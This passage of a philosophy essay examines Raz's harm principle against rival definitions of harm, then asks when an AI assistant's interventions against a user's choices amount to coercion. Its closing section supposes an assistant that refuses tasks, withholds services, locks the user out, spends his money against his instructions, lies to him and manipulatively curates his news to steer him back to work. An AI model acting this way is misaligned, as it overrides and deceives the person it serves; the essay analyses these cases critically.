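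All these examples rely on the fact that a law can prevent harm even if most of the acts it forbids are harmless. Letting the state forbid only acts that are themselves harmful or risky would avoid them, but Arthur Ripstein has an example that counts against this restriction. A man lets himself into a stranger's house, takes a nap in her bed and leaves. Nobody ever finds out and nothing comes of it. He seems to have wronged her without harming her, and most people think the law should forbid what he did.

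Edwards argues that a harm principle can allow this law if we consider what the law prevents, and not only the particular nap. If harmless trespass were legal, more people would try it, and some would find the owner at home. Other people would spend money they needed for something else on better locks, or would feel less able to enjoy their homes. These are good reasons for a law against trespass. But the carrot-juice argument has the same form, so anyone who accepts Edwards's defence has to find another way to exclude the ban on carrot juice.

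Edwards proposes two further conditions. The first is that no other way of preventing the harm would be morally better, all things considered. The state should not make something a crime if an advertising campaign would work as well and do much less damage. The mere existence of an alternative doesn't rule out criminalization, because the alternative might be worse, such as sending people to a gulag. The second condition is that the harm the law causes must not be out of proportion to the harm it prevents. He thinks this may require more than comparing totals. When officials imprison someone, they inflict harm and intend at least part of it, whereas they merely allow the harm they fail to prevent. If that makes a moral difference, a law could be disproportionate even though it prevented somewhat more harm than it caused.

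Raz's broad definition of harm helps here because it applies to what the state does as well as to what citizens do. Edwards also counts diminished prospects as harm, and he finds a great deal of it in the criminal law, well beyond what prison takes from the prisoner. The prisoner's family and employer may suffer too. Someone can lose a job because of a criminal record, even if the court imposed no penalty, or because of an accusation that never led to a conviction. People who have never been near a court may give up harmless activities for fear of coming too close to what the law forbids. Anyone who counts the anxious citizens' lost projects as a harm has to count these effects as well.

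Even so, a comparison of harms could favour the ban if enough people were frightened of carrot juice and very few people drank it. Raz can do better by asking what the anxious citizens are owed. They may well be owed treatment for their anxiety, but they are not owed a country without carrot juice, so they suffer no harm, in the sense that matters, when somebody drinks it. The same reasoning applies to the daisies, since nobody has failed in a duty to a gardener who hurts his back by bending down.

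This requirement is Raz's best answer to inflation, but it makes the charge of redundancy harder to deny. The carrot-juice case depends almost entirely on the claim that people are not due a ban. If someone insisted that the anxious citizens were due one, Raz couldn't use his definition of harm to refute her and would have to argue about what people owe each other. Some redundancy seems worth accepting to avoid a principle that would let the state ban carrot juice, but it means that harm is not an independent test of what the state may do.

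The adequacy threshold also helps keep the concept of harm from becoming too broad. When Anna lost one of twelve possible careers, she still had the adequate range of options she was due. The threshold is vague, but it prevents the state from treating every small reduction in someone's options as a ground for coercing somebody else.

Raz's limits work less well when people harm themselves. Anyone who wants to stop Paul has to say who is failing to give him what he is due. If the answer is Paul himself, his case raises the same doubt as the drinker's about whether people can owe themselves anything. If they can't, then no self-inflicted loss is a harm on this reading of Raz, and his support for paternalistic measures needs another basis.

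Raz could say that the government is failing Paul by letting him use up the options he is owed at forty. But the duty Raz describes is to provide an adequate range of options and the opportunity to choose among them, and Paul has had both and made his choice. To derive a duty to stop people from using up their options, Raz would need something like the paternalist's version of the formula, in which the government protects people from their own weakness. That version doesn't fit Paul very well, because he decided after thinking about it and not out of weakness.

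The duty requirement seems to exclude either too much or too little in cases of self-harm. If it covers only what people owe to others, it would forbid some safety laws that Raz would like to keep. If it also covers what people owe to themselves, it excludes little, and any further limits on coercion have to come from the adequacy threshold and the harm that coercion itself does.

### When both sides plead harm

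In *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, Harcourt (1999) argues that the principle was collapsing because of its success. In the 1960s, liberals such as Hart used it against conservatives such as Devlin, who defended laws against vice on moral grounds. By the 1990s, conservatives were also making arguments about harm.

Harcourt starts with the fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods that voted in November 1998 to shut down their liquor stores, bars and lounges, using a law from 1933, when Prohibition ended. By the following year, more than 15% of the city had voted itself dry, though people could still drink at home. Mayor Richard Daley called the matter a "quality of life issue" rather than calling drinking a sin, and said that people were voting for the value of their homes, and for church, children and old people.

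Harcourt finds a similar change in other disputes. Mayor Rudolph Giuliani of New York had the police enforce laws against prostitution, loitering, graffiti, begging and drinking in public, arguing that such minor disorder contributes to robbery and murder. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon proposed regulating pornography because she thought it led men to harm women, not because it was obscene. When Judge Frank Easterbrook struck down Indianapolis's version of her proposal, he accepted that pornography harms women, but he thought the harm showed its power as speech, which the constitution protects.

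Liberal arguments about drugs also changed. Reformers used to call smoking marijuana a victimless crime. Supporters of a wave of enforcement in the 1980s justified it by pointing to the harm that drugs do. After that, reformers began to talk about the harm done by the war on drugs, and called their own policy "harm reduction".

Opponents of a law against prostitution can use the same argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Michael Moore, himself a legal moralist, as saying that such a law doesn't end prostitution but leaves the trade to people willing to break the law, which raises prices and attracts organised crime. Devlin, who seems to have thought abortion wrong, similarly pointed out that it was dangerous largely because it was illegal, since only unskilled people would then perform it.

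Mill and his successors used harm as a threshold that an activity had to cross before lawmakers considered whether a ban was worthwhile. Harcourt argues that once people can make a serious case that almost any vice is harmful, the threshold no longer excludes anything. People then argue about the kinds of harm, how much there is of each, and which matter more, and the harm principle provides no way to compare them. Feinberg set aside trivial harms, but he too thought that legislators have to use their own fallible judgement when serious interests conflict.

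Harcourt shows that people on both sides claim harm, but not that their claims are true. Suppose Giuliani was mistaken and loitering has no effect on the murder rate. Then the hope of preventing murders gives the police no reason to arrest anyone for loitering. This objection would not have troubled Devlin, who thought lawmakers should go by what their society commonly believes to be wrong, whether or not the belief is true. A harm principle at least requires a law's supporters to make a claim that evidence could refute. It can't make them honest, though, and Harcourt is probably right that a determined lawmaker can usually find some harm to mention.

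Most of these stalemates would arise even under a narrower definition of harm than Raz's. Rape, murder and disease are harms on anyone's definition. When New York and San Francisco moved to close gay bathhouses in the 1980s, officials said they wanted to prevent deaths from AIDS, and a narrower definition would not have excluded that argument. The wide definition adds harms to both sides, such as the drinker's shrinking prospects and the bar owner's lost livelihood. But stalemates are a problem for any harm principle used as a complete guide to lawmaking.

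Raz can go some way towards breaking a stalemate by asking how each side's loss affects people's autonomy. Suppose the noisy bar keeps Joan, a nurse, awake so often that she is making mistakes at work and may lose her job. Victor, the owner, has spent twenty years building the place up. If the council closes the bar, its customers will lose a place they like but still have an adequate range of places to spend an evening, so their loss shouldn't count for much. But Joan and Victor could each lose something central to the life they have made.

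The harm of coercion then gives the council a reason to look for a gentler solution. It might make Victor close at eleven, or pay for soundproofing. If only closing the bar would help Joan, and the two losses are about equal, the council should leave Victor alone, because closing the bar would subject him to the council's will as well as causing his other losses. But the losses will rarely be exactly equal. If Joan's is somewhat worse, the council needs to know how much worse it has to be to justify closing the bar, and Raz has no way of measuring this. The extra harm is also small when the coercion is mild, as it would be if the council merely raised Victor's taxes.

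In the dispute over pornography, Raz would also have to judge what the material is worth. By his standard, a man who can't watch a worthless film has lost nothing of value, so the case for a ban looks stronger the less merit the film has. This might settle the matter for someone who shares Raz's judgement of the film, but it won't for anyone else, and many people hoped a harm principle would let them avoid disagreements about what is worthwhile.

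### Burning a flag in private

Raz's principle still forbids some laws. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg lists flag desecration among the traditional "morals offenses", along with adultery and cruelty to animals. Suppose Martin buys a flag, burns it at home because he is angry with his country, and tells nobody. Some of his neighbours would think this deeply wrong, a betrayal of the people who died for that flag. If they are right, may the state punish him?

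Raz's principle does not permit coercing Martin just because his act is wrong. He owned the flag, nobody is worse off, and his own prospects are the same as before he lit the stove.

Someone who wanted to ban private flag-burning might argue that knowing it was legal would harm old soldiers, making some so miserable that they lost interest in everything else. This is the carrot-juice argument again. The soldiers may be owed gratitude, pensions and medical care, but not control over what Martin does in his kitchen. She might instead argue that Martin is damaging his own character. Even if he is, he has as many options as before, and damage to his character is not a harm in Raz's sense unless it affects his ability to direct his life.

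Her best argument would be that people's options depend on their society, which will fall apart if it lets people despise its symbols. Devlin similarly argued that a society has to enforce its shared morality to survive. Raz couldn't dismiss this out of hand, since there would be few careers or marriages to choose from if society collapsed. But she would need to show that collapse was likely. Hart replied to Devlin that a society needs rules against violence and dishonesty but can change many of its other moral beliefs and survive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Devlin gave no evidence that past societies had collapsed because they stopped enforcing their morality. Without such evidence, the state can't justify coercing Martin under Raz's principle.

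The principle would also have forbidden some real laws. Almeida Ribeiro (2017) discusses two United States Supreme Court cases on laws against private sodomy between consenting adults. One law was from Georgia, and the other, from Texas, applied only to people of the same sex. Under Raz's principle, a state could not defend such a law solely on the ground that the conduct was immoral. If it claimed to be preventing disease, it would have to show that the law prevented enough disease to justify the damage it did, and that no better method was available.

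Paul has less protection than Martin. Martin has harmed nobody, so no further argument is needed to leave him alone. Paul will probably have worse options at forty than he would otherwise have had. If they will still be adequate, he hasn't fallen below what he is due, and Raz's principle forbids anyone to coerce him to protect them. If they won't be, and if people can owe it to themselves to keep their options adequate, then he is harming himself and the principle no longer forbids coercing him. His protection then depends on the burden of coercion, which is heavy if the state would have to watch his flat for ten years and much lighter if it only had to tax the game.

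## Narrower definitions of harm and what they would permit

A narrower definition of harm than Raz's might protect Paul outright. But it might also protect people whom the state ought to stop, because a state that may coerce people only to prevent harm can't use force to prevent an injury that the definition leaves out.

Tahzib sorts definitions of harm by whether they are moralised and whether they are systematic. Applying a moralised definition requires a prior view about people's rights or duties. A systematic definition comes from a single theory rather than a collection of separate rules or intuitions. Raz's definition is both, because his theory of autonomy determines what people are due. Each of the other three combinations has defenders.

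### Wrongful setbacks to interests

Feinberg's definition is moralised but unsystematic. On his official view, a person is harmed when someone else sets back their interests by violating their rights.

Feinberg's definition protects Paul. Nobody else is setting back his interests, so he suffers no harm in Feinberg's sense, however poor his prospects are at forty.

Feinberg knew he lacked a complete moral theory of which setbacks are wrongful. He thought philosophers could make progress on practical questions without settling ultimate ones, and he relied on fifteen "mediating maxims". The best known is that a setback does not count as harm if the person consented to it, so a boxer whose nose is broken in a match has not been harmed in this sense. Under another maxim, frustrating a patently wicked interest is not harm, so Feinberg treats the swindler much as Raz does. For conduct that is merely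 dangerous, Feinberg would have lawmakers consider how severe and how likely the injury is, and how valuable the conduct is.

Feinberg also held that normally harmless conduct does not become harmful merely because it upsets someone abnormally vulnerable. This gives him a shorter argument than Raz's against the ban on carrot juice, at least if few people find carrot juice traumatic. If most people did, their vulnerability would not be abnormal, and Feinberg would have to argue that drinking the juice violates nobody's rights.

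Tahzib admits that a list like Feinberg's fifteen maxims may be the best anyone can do, but he hopes for a definition that rests on fewer unexplained assumptions. He asks what the maxims have in common. It is hard to see what standard Feinberg could use to test a proposed sixteenth.

This may matter less to a legislator than to a philosopher, because fifteen widely accepted rules could restrain a government better than one theory that most people reject. But Feinberg's maxims also require the value judgements that make Raz's principle controversial. For example, a legislator applying his maxim about danger has to decide how valuable mountaineering is.

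### Worse off than what?

Someone who wants to avoid appealing to rights and duties could define harming a person as making them worse off, but would then have to say worse off than what.

On the temporal account, an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they were before. Edwards describes a doctor who maliciously gives a patient a drug that prolongs her fever. The patient is no worse off than she was before, so on this account the doctor has not harmed her. For the same reason, Raz's idle teacher would not count as having harmed anyone.

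On the counterfactual account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This handles the doctor case, because the patient would have recovered without the drug. But Tahzib argues that the account counts both too much and too little as harm. Suppose Tom buys a coffee for Kate as a kindness, finds the smell too tempting, and drinks it himself. Kate is worse off than if he had given it to her, so on this account Tom has harmed her, although he seems only to have failed to do her a favour. Now suppose Neil breaks one of Vera's legs, and Frank would have broken both if Neil had not. Vera is better off than she would otherwise have been, so on this account Neil has not harmed her.

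The broken-leg case is the more serious problem for a harm principle. The principle doesn't require the state to act against every harm, so the state could leave Tom alone because policing favours would be absurd. But if Neil's attack isn't harmful, the state isn't permitted to stop him, at least when it can't stop Frank as well.

Judith Jarvis Thomson amended the counterfactual account to deal with cases of this kind. Edwards explains her proposal with a case in which a second doctor would have poisoned the feverish patient if the first had not drugged her. Thomson considers only what the drug itself prevents. It prevents the patient from recovering, but does not itself prevent the second doctor from poisoning her. The patient's drugged condition should therefore be compared with recovery, so the first doctor has harmed her. This is an improvement, but Tahzib thinks all the leading accounts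 of this type still miss some clear harms and include some clearly harmless acts.

The non-comparative account defines harming someone as putting him in a state that is bad in itself, so it needs no baseline. By this definition, Neil has harmed Vera, because a broken leg is bad whatever Frank would have done. The account also gives the right answer in two cases that were difficult for Raz, the injection that causes ten minutes of agony and the beating of a dog.

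However, people can suffer real losses without ending up in a bad state. *Needs, harms, and liberalism* (McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, 2025) quotes an example from the philosopher Anna Folland, in which an organisation contaminates a city's water supply. The affected residents are well off, and their health worsens slightly without becoming bad. On the non-comparative account, the organisation has harmed nobody. The official who secretly removed a young man from the list of apprentices has also harmed nobody if the young man ends up reasonably content in another job.

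Unruh combines accounts of harm, which captures some harms that a single account would miss. But adding an account can only lengthen the list of harms, so it can't reduce the coercion that the harm principle permits.

### Doing without a definition

Holtug concluded from difficulties like these that no definition of harm yields a plausible harm principle. Folland disagrees and, as Tahzib reports, denies that defenders of the principle need a complete, problem-free theory of harm. Many philosophers believe that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and they rarely define harm either. Fiona Woollard, who has defended that belief at length, says that for her purposes people only need to recognise clear cases. If the lack of a definition is a reason to reject the harm principle, it seems to be a reason to reject Woollard's principle too.

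Tahzib answers that the central idea in Woollard's principle is the difference between doing and allowing, not harm, and that Woollard spends more than seventy pages analysing that difference. Harm is the central idea in the harm principle, so a defender who can't say what harm is is in the position Woollard would be in if she couldn't say how doing something differs from allowing it.

Folland seems right that a faulty definition does not refute the principle. People knew that broken bones were harmful long before philosophers compared baselines. But a limit on coercion has to work when people disagree about what is harmful. Tahzib lists loitering, refusing an easy rescue, corrupting someone's character, and injuring people with their consent among the matters on which intuitions differ. If a mayor found loitering harmful and a citizen didn't, each could state an intuition, but neither could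 show that the other was mistaken.

McLeod and colleagues take a position in between. They agree that demanding a problem-free theory is unreasonable, but they think the principle gives very little guidance without a systematic way to separate harm from other bad effects. They propose starting with needs, so that someone harms a living thing by damaging its ability to meet its needs or by creating conditions that interfere with that ability. A jaguar in a zoo may eat more regularly than a wild one, but its keepers typically harm it by leaving it unable to hunt. McLeod and colleagues also count it as harm to interfere with people's abilities to judge what is just and to form a view of the good life, both of which John Rawls thought citizens must have.

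This definition excludes mere offence, because people who are shocked or enraged can normally still meet their needs. It also covers animals, which Raz's does not. But it leaves out much ordinary damage to property. If a vandal scratches a rich man's car, the owner can still feed himself and think about justice. McLeod and colleagues can accept this, since they regard vandalism as a wrong that may justify coercion even where it isn't a harm. But a strict harm principle permits coercion only to prevent harm, so one that used their definition would not permit coercing the vandal.

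### Replacing harm with sovereignty

*Beyond the Harm Principle* argues that anyone who takes seriously Mill's remark that "over his body and mind, the individual is sovereign" must give up the harm principle, so Ripstein would stop looking for a definition of harm. His own principle forbids only wrongful interference with another person's sovereignty. It easily covers the man who naps in a stranger's bed, because she has the right to decide who uses it. Unlike Edwards, Ripstein does not have to predict what other people would do if such trespass were legal.

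Defenders of the harm principle often rely on sovereignty themselves when they explain how the principle applies. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) reports that critics have used this to argue that sovereignty is sufficient on its own and that talk of harm is superfluous.

Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, accepts that sovereignty explains some cases better than harm does, such as interference with self-sacrifice. Suppose a woman is about to give a kidney to a stranger, and a man locks her in her flat until the surgeon cancels the operation. She keeps her kidney and avoids some pain, so on many accounts of harm the man has done her good. The law may still forbid what he did, because the decision was hers. Raz could reach the same verdict by saying the man frustrated her project.

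Tadros objects that Ripstein's principle lets the state prevent harm only where there is also interference with sovereignty. This seems wrong even for competent adults. When one man beats up another, he overrides the victim's authority over his own body, but the pain and broken ribs alone seem reason enough for a law. The principle is even harder to accept for people who cannot govern themselves. Ripstein holds that someone who touches an unconscious woman takes over her powers. Tadros finds this odd, because a person in a coma has no power to do anything.

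Tadros concludes that a sound principle would be complex and would draw on harm and sovereignty as independent ideas. He is probably right, but this makes it harder to set a firm limit on state coercion. If either ground is enough to justify a law, the state may do everything that either of the simpler principles would allow.

### Harmful conduct and useful bans

A narrow definition of harm does not guarantee a strict harm principle. Edwards points out that philosophers use "the harm principle" for several claims. Some mean that the state may criminalise only harmful conduct. Others mean that it may criminalise conduct only if the ban would probably prevent harm, whether or not the conduct itself causes any. Still others mean that lawmakers must be trying to prevent harm.

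The crime of battery in English law covers unwanted touching that goes beyond what people expect at the time and place, and much of this injures nobody. A principle that lets the state punish only harmful conduct would rule out punishing the harmless cases, but a principle about preventing harm could allow it, because people who felt free to touch strangers would sometimes misjudge the situation and start a fight. A ban on a dangerous drug could meet the first principle, because taking the drug is harmful, but would fail the second if it only handed the trade to more ruthless dealers.

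Edwards reads Mill as requiring lawmakers to have the right purpose. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* examines the dispute over whether Mill would let society interfere with harmless conduct to prevent harm.

The choice between these principles depends on why someone wants a harm principle. Edwards sketches two reasons, without defending either. The first is that the state has no right to command a person unless disobedience would give somebody else a grievance. This supports a principle about conduct, because the grievance has to come from what the person did. The second is that criminal law is a clumsy tool. Officials can't control whom it will injure, and some of the people it injures won't deserve it, so perhaps only preventing harm can make it worth using. This supports a principle about prevention, and it closely resembles Raz's argument that criminal penalties damage people's options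 indiscriminately.

A principle that allows coercion to prevent harm can allow a lot of it, even if it defines harm narrowly. Suppose only physical injury counts as harm, and a few ruined gamblers mug people to pay their debts. A government could then ban gambling for everyone, provided the ban did not do disproportionate damage and no better remedy was available. If the principle allowed coercion only against conduct that is itself harmful, the government could punish only the mugging.

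### Three cases

Colin is a sane and well-informed man of fifty with no dependants. Over a year he loses his life savings at roulette, though he keeps his job and can pay his rent.

Helen hires qualified machinists and puts them to work on equipment that no other firm uses. After ten years, their old skills have lapsed and nobody else would employ them. She pays them normal wages, but she expected this to happen and never warned them.

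A salesman persuades Nadia to buy a bakery franchise. The contract binds her for life to run the shop and take no other paid work, and she can't cancel it. He didn't lie to her, she read every page, and the shop does well.

The table shows whether each definition counts these cases as harm. It does not address whether harm to oneself can justify coercion. For definitions that depend on whether people are worse off, the table uses their overall welfare.

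| Definition of harm | Colin's gambling | Helen's methods | Nadia's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raz: worse options than people are due | Only if he has too few options left and owed himself better | Yes, if they have too little choice of work and she owed them better | Only if the salesman owed it to her not to close off her options |
| Feinberg: a wrongful setback caused by someone else | No | Yes, if she had a duty to warn them | No, if her consent was voluntary enough |
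| Temporal: worse off than before | Yes | Not while the jobs last | Not while the shop does well |
| Counterfactual: worse off than otherwise | Yes | Yes, if they would have done better elsewhere | Yes, if she would have done better without it |
| Non-comparative: in a bad state | Only if he becomes ill or miserable | Only if they become ill or miserable | Only if she becomes ill or miserable |
| Folland: clear cases only | No agreed answer | No agreed answer | No agreed answer |
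| McLeod and colleagues: less able to meet needs | No, as he can still earn a living | Probably | Probably |
| Ripstein's substitute: interference with sovereignty | No | Only if her silence amounted to deceit | No, if she agreed freely |

Feinberg and Ripstein limit coercion more firmly than Raz in Colin's case, because their accounts don't depend on how many options he has left or whether he can owe himself anything. The temporal and counterfactual accounts are wider than Raz's here, because they have no threshold of adequacy and count any loss of welfare as harm.

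Helen has left the machinists dependent on her for their living. On the temporal account, she has not harmed them until she cuts their wages or dismisses them, and on the non-comparative account, perhaps not even then. Measuring people's prospects instead of their welfare would repair the temporal account, but would also bring it close to Raz's. Ripstein can object if Helen deceived her staff, but not if she warned them on their first day. Feinberg's maxim about consent would probably clear her in that case too. Raz could still ask whether the machinists had any decent alternative when they accepted.

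Nadia's case depends largely on whether her consent was voluntary enough. Feinberg would set a high standard because the contract is permanent, and consent given after an evening with a persuasive salesman might not meet it. If hers does, his definition gives the state no ground for punishing the salesman. But under any of these definitions, a court could still refuse to enforce the contract, as it could with Daniel's.

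Feinberg's advantage over Raz in Colin's case comes almost entirely from counting only what other people do. Raz could have the same advantage without changing his definition of harm if he adopted what Edwards calls a narrow harm principle, which covers only harm to others. This would protect Colin and Paul completely, and Helen would still have to answer for what she did to her staff.

Raz would then have to give up the laws he supports that protect competent people only from themselves. Losing some of these would matter little, but the narrow version would also forbid Ruth's doctors to inject her against her will. That is a serious drawback to accept in exchange for a firm limit, and Feinberg would have to accept it too, unless he could show that her refusal was not voluntary enough.

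## When an AI system's intervention amounts to coercion

The harm principle restricts only coercion, so it doesn't stop Paul's sister from telling him every Sunday that he is wasting his life. An AI system can also respond in many ways to a choice that seems bad for its user, and the principle restricts only the coercive ones.

Suppose Paul uses an AI assistant that can act for him. It pays his bills, sorts his email and keeps the records of his electrical work. Its provider has designed it to discourage choices likely to leave users with much worse options later. Paul tells it to sell his tools and let his licence lapse so that he can begin his ten years of play.

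### Seven things the system could do

The last column of the table concerns subjection of the will, which Raz objects to even when it costs a person no options.

| Response | Does it remove an option? | Does it threaten Paul? | Does it subject his will to the provider's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises him to keep his licence | No | No | No |
| Waits three days before selling the tools | For three days, if he can't sell them himself | No | A little, if he can't skip the wait |
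| Declines to sell the tools | No, if he can sell them himself | No | No |
| Stops paying his bills | Yes, if he relies on it | Only if giving in would restore the service | Yes, if the aim is to change his decision |
| Locks him out of his email and records | Yes | Only if giving in would restore his access | Yes, if the aim is to control what he does |
| Renews the licence with his money | Yes | No | Yes |
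| Tells him falsely that nobody buys used tools | No, though he may overlook one | No | Yes |

Advice is the clearest case of an intervention that does not coerce. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, lists several mild responses, such as asking users what matters most to them or reminding them that the decision is theirs. Paul can ignore all of these. A short delay is nearly as mild if he can sell the tools himself that afternoon, because the system has then only been slow to help him.

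Locking Paul out of his account is harder to classify. In *Coercion*, Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, which uses force to control what happens to a person's body, from volitional coercion, which usually works by threats. A program that closes Paul's account without making a demand neither touches him nor threatens him. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay shaped the modern debate, counted only threats and similar proposals as coercion, so on his view the lockout would not be coercive.

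Limiting coercion to threats seems too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* quotes an older definition by J. R. Lucas, who treated imprisonment as the standard example. For Lucas, one way to use force against a man is to prevent him, despite all his efforts, from doing something he wants to do and "otherwise could have done by himself alone". Paul could have read his own email if the provider had not locked him out. Scott Anderson similarly counts direct constraint as coercion when one party uses its greater power to enforce a decision about what another will do. On either view, the provider can coerce Paul without threatening him.

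### Threats, offers and baselines

Now suppose the system tells Paul that it will stop paying his bills unless he renews his licence. This could be a threat, or it could be an offer of help on new terms. The two have the same structure, and the encyclopedia points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a pharmaceutical company. The standard way to tell them apart is as follows:

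1. Split the proposal into its two halves. If Paul renews, the system keeps paying his bills, and if he doesn't, it stops.
2. Take the half he likes less, which is that it stops.
3. Compare this with a baseline, the situation he would normally be in without the proposal.
4. If it is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. Otherwise it is an offer.

Choosing the baseline is difficult. Nozick used the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean what will probably happen or what ought to happen. His example is a slave owner who beats a slave every day and then proposes to skip one beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers.

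The system has paid Paul's bills for three years, so he expects it to continue. If he has paid for the service until December, the provider owes it to him, and stopping in June would leave him worse off whether the baseline is what he expects or what he is owed. But if the service is free and either side may end it with a month's notice, the provider can stop after giving that notice without taking anything he is entitled to. Nozick would then use the course of events Paul expects as the baseline, since Paul would prefer it, and would call the proposal a threat.

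Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events in this way. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on his work, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. A provider that stops giving away a service seems to be doing much the same.

Alan Wertheimer's test handles the merchant's case better. It counts a proposal as coercive only if the proposal would leave someone worse off than he ought to be and gives him no reasonable choice but to comply. The provider of the free service does not meet the first condition as long as it gives notice. The provider that has taken Paul's money meets the first condition but perhaps not the second, because he could set up automatic payments with his bank in an afternoon. If his rent were due that night and only the system could pay it, the provider would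 meet both.

Wertheimer accepted that this makes coercion depend on prior moral judgements. As Burra reports his view, people usually have to answer the moral questions before they can say whether someone was coerced. So calling a withdrawal coercive can't show what a provider owes its users, because we must already know that to make the claim. Raz's account of harm has the same difficulty.

The view that only wrongful threats coerce creates a problem for the harm principle, which assumes that some coercion is justified. On that view, a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot isn't coercing him, so the principle has nothing to justify. Kiener describes a less demanding view, on which the threatened act need only be of a kind that would normally wrong someone. This would count the officer's threat as coercion and leave open whether it is justified, as the harm principle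 requires.

Even the provider of the free service should not use it to control Paul. Burra compares an employer who threatens to fire a woman for being late with one who threatens to fire her unless she sleeps with him. She would lose the same job in both cases, but Burra argues that employers have power over people's jobs for reasons connected with the work, and only the first employer uses that power for such a reason. Similarly, a provider may threaten to suspend Paul's account if he commits fraud with it. But whether he remains an electrician has nothing to do with running the account, so threatening to suspend it over his licence would be an abuse of power, even if the provider could properly have closed the service altogether.

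### When refusing to help becomes coercive

If the system merely declines to sell Paul's tools, it demands nothing from him. He can advertise them himself in ten minutes, and he has every option he would have had if the system had never existed. The refusal may be annoying or mistaken, and if he paid for this kind of help, the provider may owe it to him. On Raz's definition, failing to give people what they are due can harm them. But it is possible to harm someone without coercing him, and a refusal like this is usually just a failure to assist.

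Whether a refusal amounts to coercion is less clear when the user has no other system to use. Leila, who is blind, uses the same system to read her post and operate her bank account, and no other system works with her bank. She wants to leave a secure job to join a touring theatre company. The system refuses to do any more banking for her unless she stays in the job.

Joan McGregor's account of coercion, which the encyclopedia describes, fits this case well. She thinks a stronger party coerces a weaker one when it takes advantage of the weaker party's dependence on it and of its own influence over whether she suffers some serious evil. Leila depends on the system and may not be able to pay for food without it. If the system merely declined to write her resignation letter, she could ask a friend to do it, so she would not be coerced.

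The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes a similar case from Nozick, in which a drug dealer refuses to supply an addicted regular customer unless the customer beats somebody up. The dealer presumably has no duty to sell anyone drugs, but the customer's dependence gives him power over the customer. The notes also describe a difficult case for Wertheimer. If a drowning woman has no right to an easy rescue, a passer-by who demands a fortune to save her isn't threatening to violate her rights, so it is hard to say that he coerces her. Some would call this exploitation instead. Leila has a stronger claim than the customer or the drowning woman if the provider encouraged her to rely on the system, because it then owes her at least enough notice to find another way to bank.

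The provider may also have caused the dependence. David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a destitute person on an island a miserable wage while preventing her from building a boat. He thought the offer was coercive because the employer keeps her from a better position. A provider that would not let Paul copy his records to a competing system would be doing something similar on a much smaller scale. It would have made its terms harder to refuse, even if it described them as an offer he is free to turn down.

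Raz's idea of personal needs helps to show how serious a withdrawal is. Burra explains that these are the conditions a person needs to keep the life he has or has embarked on, and that a life dictated by them is not autonomous. Losing automatic bill payments would not threaten Paul's personal needs, but losing all his customers' details might if he changed his mind and went back to work. Mill noticed how much power people can have over each other without the law, writing that men "might as well be imprisoned, as excluded from the means of earning their bread". For Raz, a lesser threat can also coerce if it is enough to justify giving in to it.

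Refusal is different once the user has handed over control. A taxi driver may refuse to take a passenger to a casino, but once the passenger is in the car, the driver may not lock the doors and take him home, even if home is where he ought to be. If the system has sold Paul's tools and then refuses to release the money, it is doing more than declining to help, because it is holding something that belongs to him.

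Renewing the licence against Paul's instructions is like driving the passenger home. Paul has lost only the fee, and he can still refuse to work. Nozick would not call this coercion, since nobody has threatened Paul or made him do anything. But Paul gave the system access to his money so that it could carry out his decisions, and it has used that access to enforce the provider's decision instead. Using the access this way fits Anderson's account of coercion quite well. *SIGMA* (2026), which includes a specification for training a language model, treats the model as usurping a user's choice when it substitutes its judgement for his on his own affairs.

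### Steering without blocking

The provider might get Paul back to work without refusing him anything. Suppose the system puts job advertisements at the top of his morning summary and messages about the game at the bottom, and describes every new feature of the game as dully as possible. After two months he loses interest in the game, believing he has simply outgrown it, and renews his licence.

Paul has kept all his options, and nobody has threatened him. On Raz's view, the provider has still invaded his autonomy, because independence requires freedom from manipulation as well as coercion. The provider has arranged what Paul reads so that he will reach its conclusion without being able to assess its reasons. His decision is therefore less his own than it would have been if the system had told him every day that he was making a mistake.

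A summary has to put something first, so not all selection is manipulation. If Paul has asked for urgent messages at the top, the system can put them there. It manipulates him if its way of presenting messages works only when he doesn't notice it, instead of helping him judge. A provider could test for this by telling him what the system was doing. Good advice would be just as useful to him afterwards, but he would probably stop trusting the dull descriptions.

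Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from coercion, although the line is not always sharp. Kiener reports an argument by B. Caloia about researchers in El Paso who put mirrors in shopping trolleys so that shoppers would think about their weight while buying food. Caloia thinks the shame this causes could make the mirrors coercive for some people. That may stretch the word too far, but a measure like this can make some choices painful without removing any product from the shelf.

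If the harm principle covers only coercion, a provider that locked Paul out would have to show that it was preventing harm, while one that lied to him would not. Raz has good reason to avoid this odd result, since manipulation also subjects a person's will to someone else's. A follower of Raz should therefore demand the same sort of justification for manipulation as for coercion.

AI systems also make mistakes. If the system misreads some prices and tells Paul that nobody buys used tools, he may make the same decision as he would have if the provider had set out to deceive him, but nobody has manipulated him. Burra makes a similar point with an art dealer who sells a fake Vermeer. What the dealer owes the buyer depends on whether he lied or made an innocent mistake, and on which of them was better placed to discover the fake. A provider that knew its system often misread such prices and did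 nothing about it would be more to blame than one that could not have known.

A related question is whose will Paul is subject to. Kiener notes that almost all theorists think only a person or group can coerce, not mere circumstances. If a software fault shuts Paul out of his account, he is stuck just as he would be if a storm had cut the power. But if the provider designed the lockout, he is subject to the provider's will, even though no employee has ever heard of him. In an intermediate case, the provider discovers a behaviour that nobody intended and decides to keep it, and the behaviour then seems to become the provider's policy. Perhaps some AI systems could have wills of their own, but being subject to the system's will instead would be little better for Paul.

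### Raz's test for authority

A provider that coerces Paul needs more than a good reason for him to stay at work. His neighbour may have an equally good reason, but that doesn't entitle her to hide his tools. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises this problem for AI systems designed to help people flourish, and leaves open whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing.

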